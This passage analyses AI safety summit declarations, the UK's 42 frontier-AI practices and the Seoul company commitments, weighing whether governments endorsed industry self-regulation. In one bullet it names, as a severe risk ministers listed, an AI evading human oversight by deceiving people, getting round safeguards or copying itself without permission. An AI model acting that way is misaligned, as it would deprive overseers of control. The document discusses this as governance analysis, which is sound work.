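Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had questioned Stilgoe about the origin of "frontier AI", led a quick comparison of the 42 practices with the published policies of six companies, not including Inflection. He, Lannquist and colleagues published it as *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Fifteen reviewers, with backgrounds in AI safety, regulation and forecasting, gave a policy two points if it met a practice, one if it might, and none if it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score.

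| Company | Score | Stronger on | Lost points mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Capability scaling | Data input controls and audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Most areas; a dedicated team screens data requests | Capability scaling, with a policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Security controls | Capability scaling, where it pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Safety research | Capability scaling, with a policy still unpublished |
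| Amazon | 58% | Physical security of data centres | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | Research on risks | Security controls; misuse |

Anthropic's top score of 82% is about 69 points out of 84. A company could get that score by clearly meeting as few as 27 of the 42 practices and perhaps meeting the rest, so it does not mean that Anthropic met 82% of them.

The scores are weak evidence of how safely each company worked. The reviewers scored only what companies had written, so a company that audited its training data but forgot to mention it would lose points. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought something similar had happened to Anthropic, which seemed to have read the question on data as being only about users' data. The companies were also answering nine broad questions, and Anthropic, at least, had written its answers three weeks before the list of 42 practices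 came out. It may have left out some practices because nobody had asked about them.

The scores are better evidence on copying. If officials had copied one company's answers, that company would have scored close to 100%. Officials could instead have combined each company's best practices, in which case every company would fall short somewhere even though the list contained nothing new. The practices that none of the six met are evidence against this. No company both invited outsiders to examine its training data and shared the findings of its own audits. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes being able to withdraw a model or return to an earlier version at short notice. All six were also weak on sharing information with governments. On these points, at least, officials asked for things they could not have found in the companies' policies.

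Capability scaling was not common practice either. The UK government claimed in its press release that "several" firms were already doing it, but Anthropic was the only one of the six to have published a policy. All six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", so that item only repeated what the companies were already doing. The reviewers suspected that its wording was too broad.

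Meta's low score partly reflects how it releases its models. The section on misuse deals mainly with models that people use through the developer's own service, where the developer can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. Meta lets people download its models, after which it can do few of these things. The government acknowledged that developers who release models this way could not use many of the methods.

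### A menu that nobody has to order from

The government left the companies free to ignore any of these gaps. In Emerging Processes, the UK government calls the list a "potential menu" and writes that it is "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". It considers the companies best placed to decide which practices apply to them, and warns that the list is not government policy that anyone must carry out. Yet the same document does "suggest" two areas beyond the July commitments and aims to show what good policy might look like. In effect, officials recommended individual practices but would not tell a company which ones it needed. A company could set up a channel for reporting bugs, skip the preparations for a pause, and still have used the list as intended.

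A demanding practice proposed by a research institute binds a company no more than an easy one from the company's own website if both are optional. Anthropic scored 82% and Meta 48%, but neither faced legal consequences under the list. Donelan hoped that publication would start a race to the top, and the list did give outsiders a way to assess the companies within days. But the people who assessed them called for regulation. In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that society cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation, and wanted regulators to be able to intervene at each stage of development, as they do with new medicines.

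The UK government's defence, given in its press release, was that safety "best practices have not yet been established for frontier AI development". In the list itself, it conceded that some of the practices might turn out to be unworkable or undesirable. This is a reasonable argument about testing, because a test written into law in 2023 might well have been a bad one. METR, which wanted stricter rules in the long run, also described the science of evaluating models for catastrophic risk as very new, and worried about tests that miss real dangers or constantly raise false alarms.

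The argument is weaker for security, the area with the most practices. Screening staff, checking suppliers and planning for a break-in were already well established, and the government's own agencies had published guidance on them. Reporting accidents to the authorities doesn't need a mature science either, although officials pointed out that the right authority to receive such reports might not exist yet, and Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute only the day before the list was published.

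The government could also have presented the list as a stage on the way to law, as its sources had. The White House called the July commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on much the same issues came into force. An Associated Press report, published by PBS as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that it was unclear who would audit the companies or hold them to account in the meantime. METR stated that it did not intend scaling policies as a substitute for regulation, in a paragraph it had revised on 26 October after readers worried that it could be read as saying the opposite. Emerging Processes, published the next day, contained no comparable statement. In it, the government said that it expected to update the list as the science advanced, but not that any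 of it should become compulsory.

Some critics thought the government had asked for the wrong things from the start. Stilgoe doubted that companies could assess their own risks honestly, and he argued in his summit-week essay *Figuring on Biggering* that capability scaling could not be trusted to give an honest assessment of AI risk.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes that smarter-than-human AI could wipe out humanity, found most of the nine requests reasonable but thought they left out the most important measures. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies may use, to monitor advanced chips and halt their improvement, and to have independent assessors judge whether a company should be allowed to continue at all. He also asked what would happen if the leading companies found a danger they couldn't fix while smaller groups were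 only slightly behind them. A pause by the leaders would then delay the danger only briefly, and he saw no government plan for that case.

Soares was commenting on the nine areas, not the 42 practices, which do include outside evaluators and independent audits. But under Emerging Processes, the company invites the evaluators in and decides what to do about their findings, whereas his assessors would help determine whether the company could continue. Few governments shared his estimate of the danger, and halting progress in chips would have been an extreme step for any of them. His narrower objection doesn't depend on that estimate. States impose limits on computing power and requirements for independent permission to continue, so these were unlikely to appear in a list of practices for companies to choose from.

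## What did the governments' declarations require of anyone?

The declarations from the four summits put no legal duty on any company. Governments, unlike the companies and research institutes behind the British list, can turn good practice into law, but they never promised at the summits to do so. They mostly promised one another to keep meeting, pay for research and share what they learned. The most specific promise came at Seoul, where ministers planned to work out together when a frontier model becomes severely dangerous. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but no summit text since then contains an agreed threshold.

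| Text | What governments undertook | How they treated companies | Date set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Resolve" to cooperate and to support a research network | "Encourage" them to be open about their plans for dangerous capabilities | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Statement on safety testing, 2023 | "Plan" to invest in public testing | Companies accept a responsibility to test their own models | Shared standards "in due course" |
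| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | "Strive" to promote cooperation on safety research | "Note" the companies' commitments | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "Plan" to identify risk thresholds | "Encourage" accountability | Proposals before Paris |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Affirm shared priorities | "Note" earlier voluntary commitments | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | "Take note of" voluntary schemes | "Recognize" the importance of industry-led measures | None |

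None of the declarations sets a penalty for failing to act or gives anyone the job of checking. The leaders at Seoul wrote that they intended to "report progress" on safety science, but they did not say to whom or when.

### A strong responsibility at Bletchley

In the Bletchley declaration, published by the UK government, governments asked more of frontier AI developers than of anyone else. They said these developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" that includes safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". But they did not specify which tests a company should run, who should see the results, or what result should stop a release. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" on their plans for dealing with harmful capabilities. Each company decides for itself what is appropriate to the context, because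 nobody else has been given that job.

Governments committed themselves to just as little. They agreed that countries "should consider the importance" of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The phrase "pro-innovation" probably came from the British hosts, who had used it in the title of their white paper on AI regulation that March. But the signatories also listed regulation among the matters that urgently needed attention, and their agenda included risk-based policies in each country and more transparency from private developers. They left each country to decide later whether to impose rules, so the declaration is poor evidence that governments accepted company promises as a substitute.

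The announcements made the second day's agreement on testing sound firmer than its written terms were. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models together before release. A UK Government (2023) press release called it a plan. But in the chair's statement from the UK government, the participants only recognised that collaboration was important.

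The statement divides the work between developers and governments. Developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety tests, and to find technical ways to reduce the risks. Governments accept an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluate the models, before and after release. They plan to pay for public testing capacity "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where the model will be used, if they can do so safely. Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's access to their models, but the statement doesn't oblige any company to provide access.

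The biggest gap is in what happens after a test. If a government's evaluators found that a new model gave real help with a biological weapon, under the statement they could tell the developer and perhaps other governments. They could not delay the release, and the developer had not promised to delay it either.

### Sunak's case for waiting

Sunak argued for leaving things this way, at least for a time. He said governments did not yet understand the systems well enough to write sensible laws about them. Only the companies that built new models had tested them for safety, and he said companies should not "mark their own homework". Governments therefore first had to build their own expertise, which was the purpose of the new AI Safety Institute. Binding requirements, he thought, would probably follow.

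This argument is better than his critics allowed. Lawmakers who can't measure a danger may ban the wrong thing. And a prime minister who wanted to leave the companies alone would not have needed to set up a public body to examine their products. In his speech at Bletchley, he told the companies' chief executives, in effect, that their monopoly on safety testing "must change".

But an argument for waiting needs some idea of when the wait will end. The institute was to have its tests ready in time for the models due out in 2024, and South Korea and France had agreed to host further summits, but Sunak set no date for a decision on legislation. He also didn't explain what governments would have to know before making one. Each new generation of models brings abilities that nobody has studied, so a government that waits until it understands the technology could wait indefinitely.

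A promise to review the question by a fixed date would have committed him to very little. He had to face an election by January 2025 and could hardly bind his successor, but he could have asked the institute to report which practices were ready to become law.

His point about companies marking their own homework has an implication he didn't draw. Outside testing improves on self-assessment only if the results have consequences. Under the Bletchley arrangements, a company could do badly in the institute's tests and release the model anyway.

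### What the leaders at Seoul "noted"

Six months later, the companies had their own text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and governments had to decide how to treat it. This was their obvious opportunity to ratify self-regulation, if they had meant to.

The Seoul Declaration mentions the companies' commitments in half a sentence. In the Australian government's copy, the leaders "recognize the particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI "and, in this regard, note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". They expressed more support for other documents. They "welcome" their own statement on safety science and the updated AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and they "continue to focus on supporting" a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries drew up in 2023 in the Hiroshima Process. By comparison, the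 leaders used "note" to acknowledge the companies' text without expressing an opinion of it.

The ministers who met the next day did not mention the commitments. On paper, then, governments at Seoul did not endorse the companies' promises or adopt them as their own policy. They also didn't offer to monitor them, ask for reports, or say what they would do if a company broke its word. This could be read as caution about a text that governments had not negotiated, or as a convenient way to take credit for the promises without responsibility for them. The British government did take credit, calling the 16 companies' signatures "a world first" in its press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

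The ministers went further than the leaders in one respect. They recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier AI in their own jurisdictions, which is the closest governments came at any summit to accepting that regulating frontier AI was their job. But recognising a role did not commit them to carrying it out. The ministers' statement uses the word "committed" only in the parts on innovation and inclusivity, for aims such as easier access to AI resources for small firms and better AI education, while the verbs it uses on safety are recognise, acknowledge, affirm and plan.

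### What happened to the shared thresholds?

The ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds could have changed the relationship between governments and companies. A company that sets its own threshold can also raise it. If governments had agreed on one, anyone could have compared the company's threshold with a public standard, and a legislature could later have made that standard law.

The ministers at Seoul signed a plan to work with the private sector, civil society and academia to identify risk thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris. The plan did not commit them to producing any proposals. Public accounts described a larger promise. According to the British press release, countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". Donelan explained there that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release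 their models", while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The headline on Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* went further, saying that 27 nations and the EU were going to set "red lines".

They did make a start. The ministers described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks:

- helping non-state actors in a meaningful way to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons;
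- evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself and adapting without permission.

These are categories of danger, but a threshold also needs a level. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook gives a would-be poisoner some help, but much less than one that can work out why his synthesis failed. The ministers did not say how much help is "meaningful" or how to measure it. They only listed factors an assessment might consider, such as the model's safeguards and how widely people use it.

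The statement from the February 2025 Paris summit contained no agreed threshold. The New Delhi Declaration, a year later, did not address thresholds either, and the words "frontier", "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. Officials may have continued the work or reached an agreement elsewhere, for example among the national safety institutes, which had also planned to share test data and write testing guidelines.

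No public evidence shows that companies asked ministers to drop the plan. A simpler explanation is political. Sunak's government lost office in July 2024 and President Biden's in January 2025, so two of the plan's most important backers were gone before the deadline. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that the new American vice president, J.D. Vance, had gone to Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". France, as host, also had its own priorities.

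Whatever the cause, the only thresholds to come out of the summits were those that companies had promised to set for themselves, so the companies kept their discretion. This is the strongest support in the governments' texts for the self-regulation claim, but it comes from what governments failed to finish rather than from what they agreed to.

### Less to sign in Paris and New Delhi

The Paris statement was even less demanding than the Seoul texts, but two governments still refused to sign it. Those that signed affirmed broad priorities, such as wider access to AI and less damage to the environment, and noted the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits.

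Britain and the United States seem to have refused to sign for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. The United States gave no official reason, as the Law Gazette noted, but Vance warned in his speech against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity.

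If both explanations are sincere, no redraft could have satisfied both governments. The British explanation is open to doubt, though. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the British government disagreed with. One might also have expected a government that wanted more clarity on global governance to press for the thresholds its predecessor had announced at Seoul.

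The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration, in the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs. Governments "take note of" a voluntary charter on access to AI, a voluntary collection of successful uses and a voluntary network of scientific institutions. In the conclusion, they describe the summit's guidelines and principles in general as "voluntary and non-binding".

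The part on secure and trusted AI comes closer to endorsing self-regulation than any other government text from the summits. In it, governments "recognize the importance of" several things, including "industry-led voluntary measures", which they had only noted at Seoul. The same sentence includes "appropriate policy frameworks", which could mean legislation, so the governments did not choose self-regulation over law. Most critics made their case against Bletchley instead.

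The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a working document for EU member states dated 10 February, contains a revised draft with the same phrase. That was nine days before governments met to adopt the declaration, so the phrase was not a last-minute concession at the summit. The text received only small corrections after that. The draft doesn't record who proposed what, so the phrase could have come from India, from Washington or from a company that had spoken to either. Since the draft was already a revision, governments may also have cut stronger language earlier.

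The text demanded so little that it was easy to sign. Governments kept joining after the summit, so press counts fall short of the 92 names on the ministry's list. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the three days after 21 February. The official list later gained one more name. It includes both Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran, Israel and the United States.

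American support is the most surprising, because Kratsios had told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be "local", and that countries should not join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The New Delhi Declaration is arguably purely symbolic. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reads the signature more hopefully, as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even while it opposes binding international rules and new international bodies.

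Kratsios said that policy frameworks, some of them regulatory, were necessary to earn the public's trust, and he wanted rules for particular uses and sectors. He also spoke of a national framework for the United States, covering matters such as children, censorship, intellectual property and workers. His list did not include the severe risks that ministers had described at Seoul. He announced an initiative to develop "industry-led" standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

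### Who wanted the declarations weak?

The capture explanation has three rivals, and each of them explains some of the summits better than others.

The hosts' own aims gave them little reason to propose duties for developers. Sunak had rejected early regulation before the Bletchley summit, and the declaration uses his government's term "pro-innovation". India wanted a summit about access and development. Brookings, whose researchers attended, described the Indian event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", with 300,000 people invited.

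Disagreement between states best explains why the most widely supported declarations were so vague. China signed at Bletchley but did not take part in the leaders' session on testing. It attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join the agreement on thresholds, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported. New Delhi's declaration was the vaguest and won by far the most support. The comparison is rough because each host invited different countries, but it fits the idea that governments weakened the texts to win more signatures.

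The small groups were cautious even though they did not have to persuade China. The same eleven parties, all on friendly terms, took part in the testing statement and the Seoul Declaration, and the EU was completing binding rules in the AI Act. They could have agreed to report each year on what they had done or to publish their test results. They may have thought binding rules belonged in national law, as the Bletchley Declaration implies. Industry influence is also more plausible here than elsewhere, because ten AI companies took part in the session on testing.

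American hostility to global governance accounts for much of what happened in 2025 and 2026, but it came too late to explain Bletchley or Seoul, where Biden's government represented the United States.

The ministers at Seoul took up the idea of risk thresholds from METR and Anthropic, but that does not show that the industry had captured them. They proposed to identify the thresholds jointly with outsiders, which would have reduced each company's freedom to choose its own. The only public draft of a declaration, from New Delhi, does not show governments removing a duty either.

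The declarations are weak enough to satisfy any company that wanted to avoid rules. Judging by the texts, the governments' own wishes and disagreements can explain most of that weakness, though industry may also have influenced the declarations, particularly in the smaller meetings.

Switzerland has announced that it will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, according to Brookings. The United Nations planned to hold its first global forum on AI in July 2026. Kratsios had complained in New Delhi that the UN's dialogue on AI governance maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". The Swiss government signed the ministers' statement at Seoul and could put shared thresholds back on the agenda. It would have to persuade the United States to accept them in a declaration or go without a US signature, as France did.

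## What did companies promise at Seoul and New Delhi, and who wrote the promises?

Companies made more specific promises at Seoul than governments did at any of the four summits. Sixteen firms promised to decide in advance how much risk from a frontier model would be too much, and not to develop or deploy a model they couldn't keep below that level. But each company chooses the level, judges whether its own model has passed it, and can change its approach if it gives its reasons in public. The evidence on who drafted these promises is thin and partly contradictory. In New Delhi, 21 months later, companies added one promise on usage data and another on testing in more languages, neither of which addresses dangerous capabilities.

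### The signatories at Seoul

Nine of the 16 companies on the UK government's list were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Two were South Korean, Naver and Samsung Electronics, and two came from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that four more joined three days before the Paris summit: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

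The commitments are separate from the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which 14 companies made on the second day of the summit, though Google, IBM, Samsung and Naver joined both. According to TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development*, the 14 companies promised to "minimise risks" and to help vulnerable people through AI, but did not say how they would provide that help.

### The eight commitments

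The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made eight numbered promises, grouped under three outcomes. They also agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. The table follows AGORA's copy of the text. Nobody outside each company is responsible for checking its performance, so in most cases the company judges its own performance by default.

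| Commitment | What the company promises | Who decides whether it has done so | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome 1: managing risk** | | | |
| I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment | The company | Tests before and during training "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has breached them | The company, with input from "trusted actors" | Home government's input "as appropriate" |
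| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | Readers can check the explanation; the company judges the safeguards | Choice of safeguards |
| IV | Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it | The company | Goes ahead if its own assessment allows |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | The company | No minimum amount |
| **Outcome 2: accountability** | | | |
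| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | The company | Meaning of "sufficient" |
| **Outcome 3: transparency** | | | |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out I–VI | The company, which decides what to withhold | Exceptions for added risk and commercial information |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in its assessments | Readers can check that an explanation exists | "If at all" |

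Under commitment I, a company must assess a model before deploying it, but only has to do so before and during training "as appropriate". The British list of October 2023 had also recommended tests during training. The difference matters if a model is dangerous before release, for instance because someone could steal it. The company should also consider the results of outside evaluations, again as appropriate, but it does not promise to give any outside evaluator access.

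Commitment II has more detail on how a company should present its thresholds than on where it should set them. The company should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. Someone should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text doesn't specify who. The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements the company's home government is party to. This provision would have meant much more if ministers had carried out their plan for shared thresholds. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition.

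Under commitment III, companies promise to explain their safeguards, but not to meet a particular standard of protection. The text gives two examples of safeguards, changing how a model behaves and securing the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). A company with weak security could fulfil commitment III by describing that security accurately. It would then have to judge for itself, under commitment IV, that the remaining risk was acceptable. Commitment V says that companies will take account of international standards and emerging best practice as they improve their methods, but it doesn't oblige them to adopt any particular standard.

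Under Outcome 2, companies promise to be "accountable", which usually means accountable to somebody else. The only commitment under it requires each company to make people responsible for carrying out the earlier promises and to keep its internal arrangements under review. The company doesn't have to answer to a regulator, an auditor or the other signatories.

The promise of transparency has a large exception, as Computer Weekly noted. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company therefore weighs its own commercial interest against the public's interest in knowing. It should still share the withheld information with trusted actors, including its home government, as appropriate.

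A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the 16 original signatories had its headquarters in Britain, unless London-based Google DeepMind is counted separately from Google. So although the British government co-hosted the summit and announced the promises, it could seldom claim the role they gave to home governments.

Commitment VIII is the easiest to satisfy, because a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. Under it, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the safety framework and the company's adherence to it.

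### When a model passes the threshold

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. It publishes the threshold, explains the choice, and asks its home government for advice if it thinks that appropriate.

The company then trains a new model and tests it before release, as commitment I requires. From the results, its staff conclude that the model has passed the threshold. This doesn't yet stop the release, because the text defines the threshold as the point where a risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The company therefore turns to the safeguards it described under commitment III. It trains the model to refuse questions about pathogens, adds software that blocks dangerous answers, and tightens security around the weights.

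Commitment IV now applies, so companies may develop and deploy the model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and the companies assess it themselves. If a company's staff decide that the safeguards are good enough, releasing the model is consistent with the commitment, even if a government laboratory has tested the same model and disagrees.

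If the staff decide the opposite, they can try other safeguards. If none of them work, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would plainly break its word if it admitted that its safeguards had failed and released the model anyway. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a "strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. That describes the wording fairly, but the promise takes effect only after the company itself concludes that its safeguards have failed, probably after spending a great deal of money on the model.

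The company could also decide that its original threshold was too cautious, raise it, and find that the model now falls below it. The opening paragraph of the commitments allows approaches to "evolve" with the science, provided that the company explains the change and its reasons in public updates. Outsiders could then object, but the text doesn't require the company to publish the update before releasing the model, or to get anyone to accept its reasons.

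The commitments set no penalty, whichever route the company takes. They include no fine, complaints procedure or provision for removing a company from the list. A company that released the model against its own findings would break a public promise, but any consequences would have to come from customers, employees, the press or a law outside the commitments.

Another difficulty is that companies can define thresholds by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or where people will use the model. If one company defines its threshold by capability, the model above has crossed it, and safeguards cannot change that, although they may make the release acceptable. If a second company defines its threshold by the risk that remains after safeguards, the same model may never cross it. Only the first company would appear to have breached its threshold, even though both had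 taken the same precautions.

There is a reasonable defence of letting companies set the thresholds. Governments had none to offer at the time, and a published threshold gives outsiders a definite standard to hold a company to. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), said in the UK government's announcement that he expected the commitments to "help the public to judge" whether companies were doing enough.

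This depends on someone reading the frameworks. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the text as perhaps the best commitment short of every company adopting a specific scaling policy. But its author thought people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies contained or whether companies followed them, and focused instead on the simpler point that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not.

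### What was new, and for whom?

Only three of the 16 companies had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024): Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR says the passages it quotes from these policies expand on the "high-level objectives" of the Seoul text, so the companies' own policies were more detailed than the Seoul text. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) found the core elements of such policies in Seoul commitments I to IV.

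Anthropic had little to add on the main points because it had already tied safeguards to levels of danger and promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's December 2023 framework rated models from low to critical in several areas of danger. The company would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. For both companies, the promise not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case restated an existing rule.

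The Seoul text was firmer than Google DeepMind's policy, however. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit, and planned to implement it by early 2025. It described the capabilities that would call for stronger protection, but said only that it might pause development or deployment after an alarming test result. At Seoul, Google signed a text in which companies "commit" not to proceed if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

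All three companies also accepted some duties to outsiders, besides those on thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic, whose 2023 policy had made no general promise to notify governments, agreed at Seoul that it should give trusted actors details it could not make public. This was weaker than the notification British officials had recommended. Under the Seoul text, each company decides which government receives what, and no particular test result requires it to report.

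Much more was new for the other 13 companies, which had to write a framework, choose thresholds and say publicly that they would stop in an extreme case. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft had already promised practices such as red teaming and protecting model weights when they signed the White House commitments in July 2023, but they had not promised to set limits on the risk they would accept.

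The security firm NCC Group wrote in *News reaction global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments* that the outcomes matched the "objectives and current practices of most frontier AI companies". This is fair for the objectives and several familiar practices, but it overstates what companies were doing on thresholds, since 13 of the 16 had no detailed published policy on them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with such policies by December 2025, out of the 20 that had signed by then.

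The text also suited companies that already had a framework. OpenAI's Anna Makanju, quoted by the UK government, called it a step towards "broader implementation" of practices like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. She was "particularly glad" that it emphasised refining approaches as the science developed, which also allows companies to change them. OpenAI could encourage its rivals to adopt something like its own policy without losing control of that policy. Its rivals could also keep control of their policies, because the text lets each company choose its own thresholds.

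### Who drafted the Seoul commitments?

People often describe the commitments as a joint product of governments and companies. The best evidence is a statement by South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, in the UK government's announcement. He welcomed commitments "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the South Korean and British governments. As a minister of a host country, he was in a position to know. But he didn't describe the drafting, and "established" may mean that the companies wrote the text or only that they agreed to it.

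Others quoted in the same announcement gave the governments a larger role. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, thanked Britain and South Korea for their "leadership developing a framework" to deal with risks from frontier models. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, admired their leadership in "establishing these commitments", using the same verb the Korean minister had applied to the companies. Amazon and OpenAI said they were proud or glad to "endorse" all or part of the commitments, which suggests that someone else had drafted the text. But press statements are rarely worded that carefully, and a company can endorse a document it helped to write.

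British officials said they had "secured" the commitments. Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then director and chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute, also wrote in *Our First Year* that "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies". The verb would fit whether officials wrote a text and collected signatures, negotiated it line by line, or asked the companies for a draft.

AGORA's database classes the text as a proposal by a private-sector company, but that label doesn't prove a company wrote it. The entry names no company as the proposer, and its summary describes the document as an announcement on behalf of the two governments. An editor may have chosen the label because companies made the promises.

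The Seoul commitments' definition of frontier AI closely follows the British one from October 2023. Their opening section lists eight "current best practices" that correspond to the eight White House commitments, in the same order. The list includes using AI on the world's greatest challenges, which the British list had dropped, and restores the firmer promise to develop and deploy ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images. The drafters evidently worked from the American text for this list.

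The thresholds and the promise to stop resemble the companies' scaling policies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of Britain's approach to AI regulation, says that the commitments were inspired by the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is very plausible for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose policies were several months old. Google DeepMind published its framework only four days before the commitments were announced, when the two governments had presumably already agreed most of the wording with companies from three continents. The drafters may have seen the framework before publication, or the approaching summit may have encouraged Google DeepMind to publish it.

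Officials could have found these ideas without going directly to the companies. METR had helped develop the idea of scaling policies, and the British government had recommended its own version. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the Seoul promise as one to publish policies on "responsible capability scaling", the British term, though the phrase does not appear in the commitments.

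The same circle of specialists was also active around the Seoul summit. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), some of its staff worked on secondment that year at the British technology department and the AI Safety Institute. GovAI attended the summit and afterward gave some companies feedback on their frameworks. In November 2024, it and the institute ran a conference on the commitments for about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society. Officials and companies could have exchanged ideas through these contacts, but the contacts do not show that anyone at GovAI drafted the commitments.

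Who wrote the promises is still undocumented. Officials and companies probably drafted them together, since companies seldom sign promises about their own products without commenting on the wording, but the direct evidence is little more than one ambiguous sentence from a minister. An early draft or the correspondence between officials and companies would be much better evidence. The self-regulation claim would be much stronger if these showed that companies had struck out officials' proposal for outside approval of the thresholds. If officials had instead written "as appropriate" into the first draft themselves, the wording would be better evidence of the governments' own preferences.

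### What did Bengio and the British government want to happen next?

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models. But he said in the UK government's press release that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitment would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. If they were right, companies could make their promises immediately while legislators worked on something stronger.

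The British government was less clear about this. Computer Weekly asked the technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The magazine cited an April 2024 report by Politico that three of four developers had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access to models that all four had agreed to at Bletchley. A spokesperson replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves", called the commitments a "historic first" and said that they set a precedent for global standards. The spokesperson gave no date for mandatory rules and did not address the problem of access.

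When a reporter asked about binding rules, the government cited the voluntary commitments as evidence of progress. This answer supports the self-regulation claim better than the Seoul Declaration does, since leaders only noted the companies' promises there. But the government didn't say that the commitments made legislation unnecessary, and Sunak had suggested six months earlier that binding requirements would probably come in time.

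### The promises at New Delhi

By 2026 the summits and the companies' new promises had shifted focus from the risks of frontier AI to what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls its "real-world impact".

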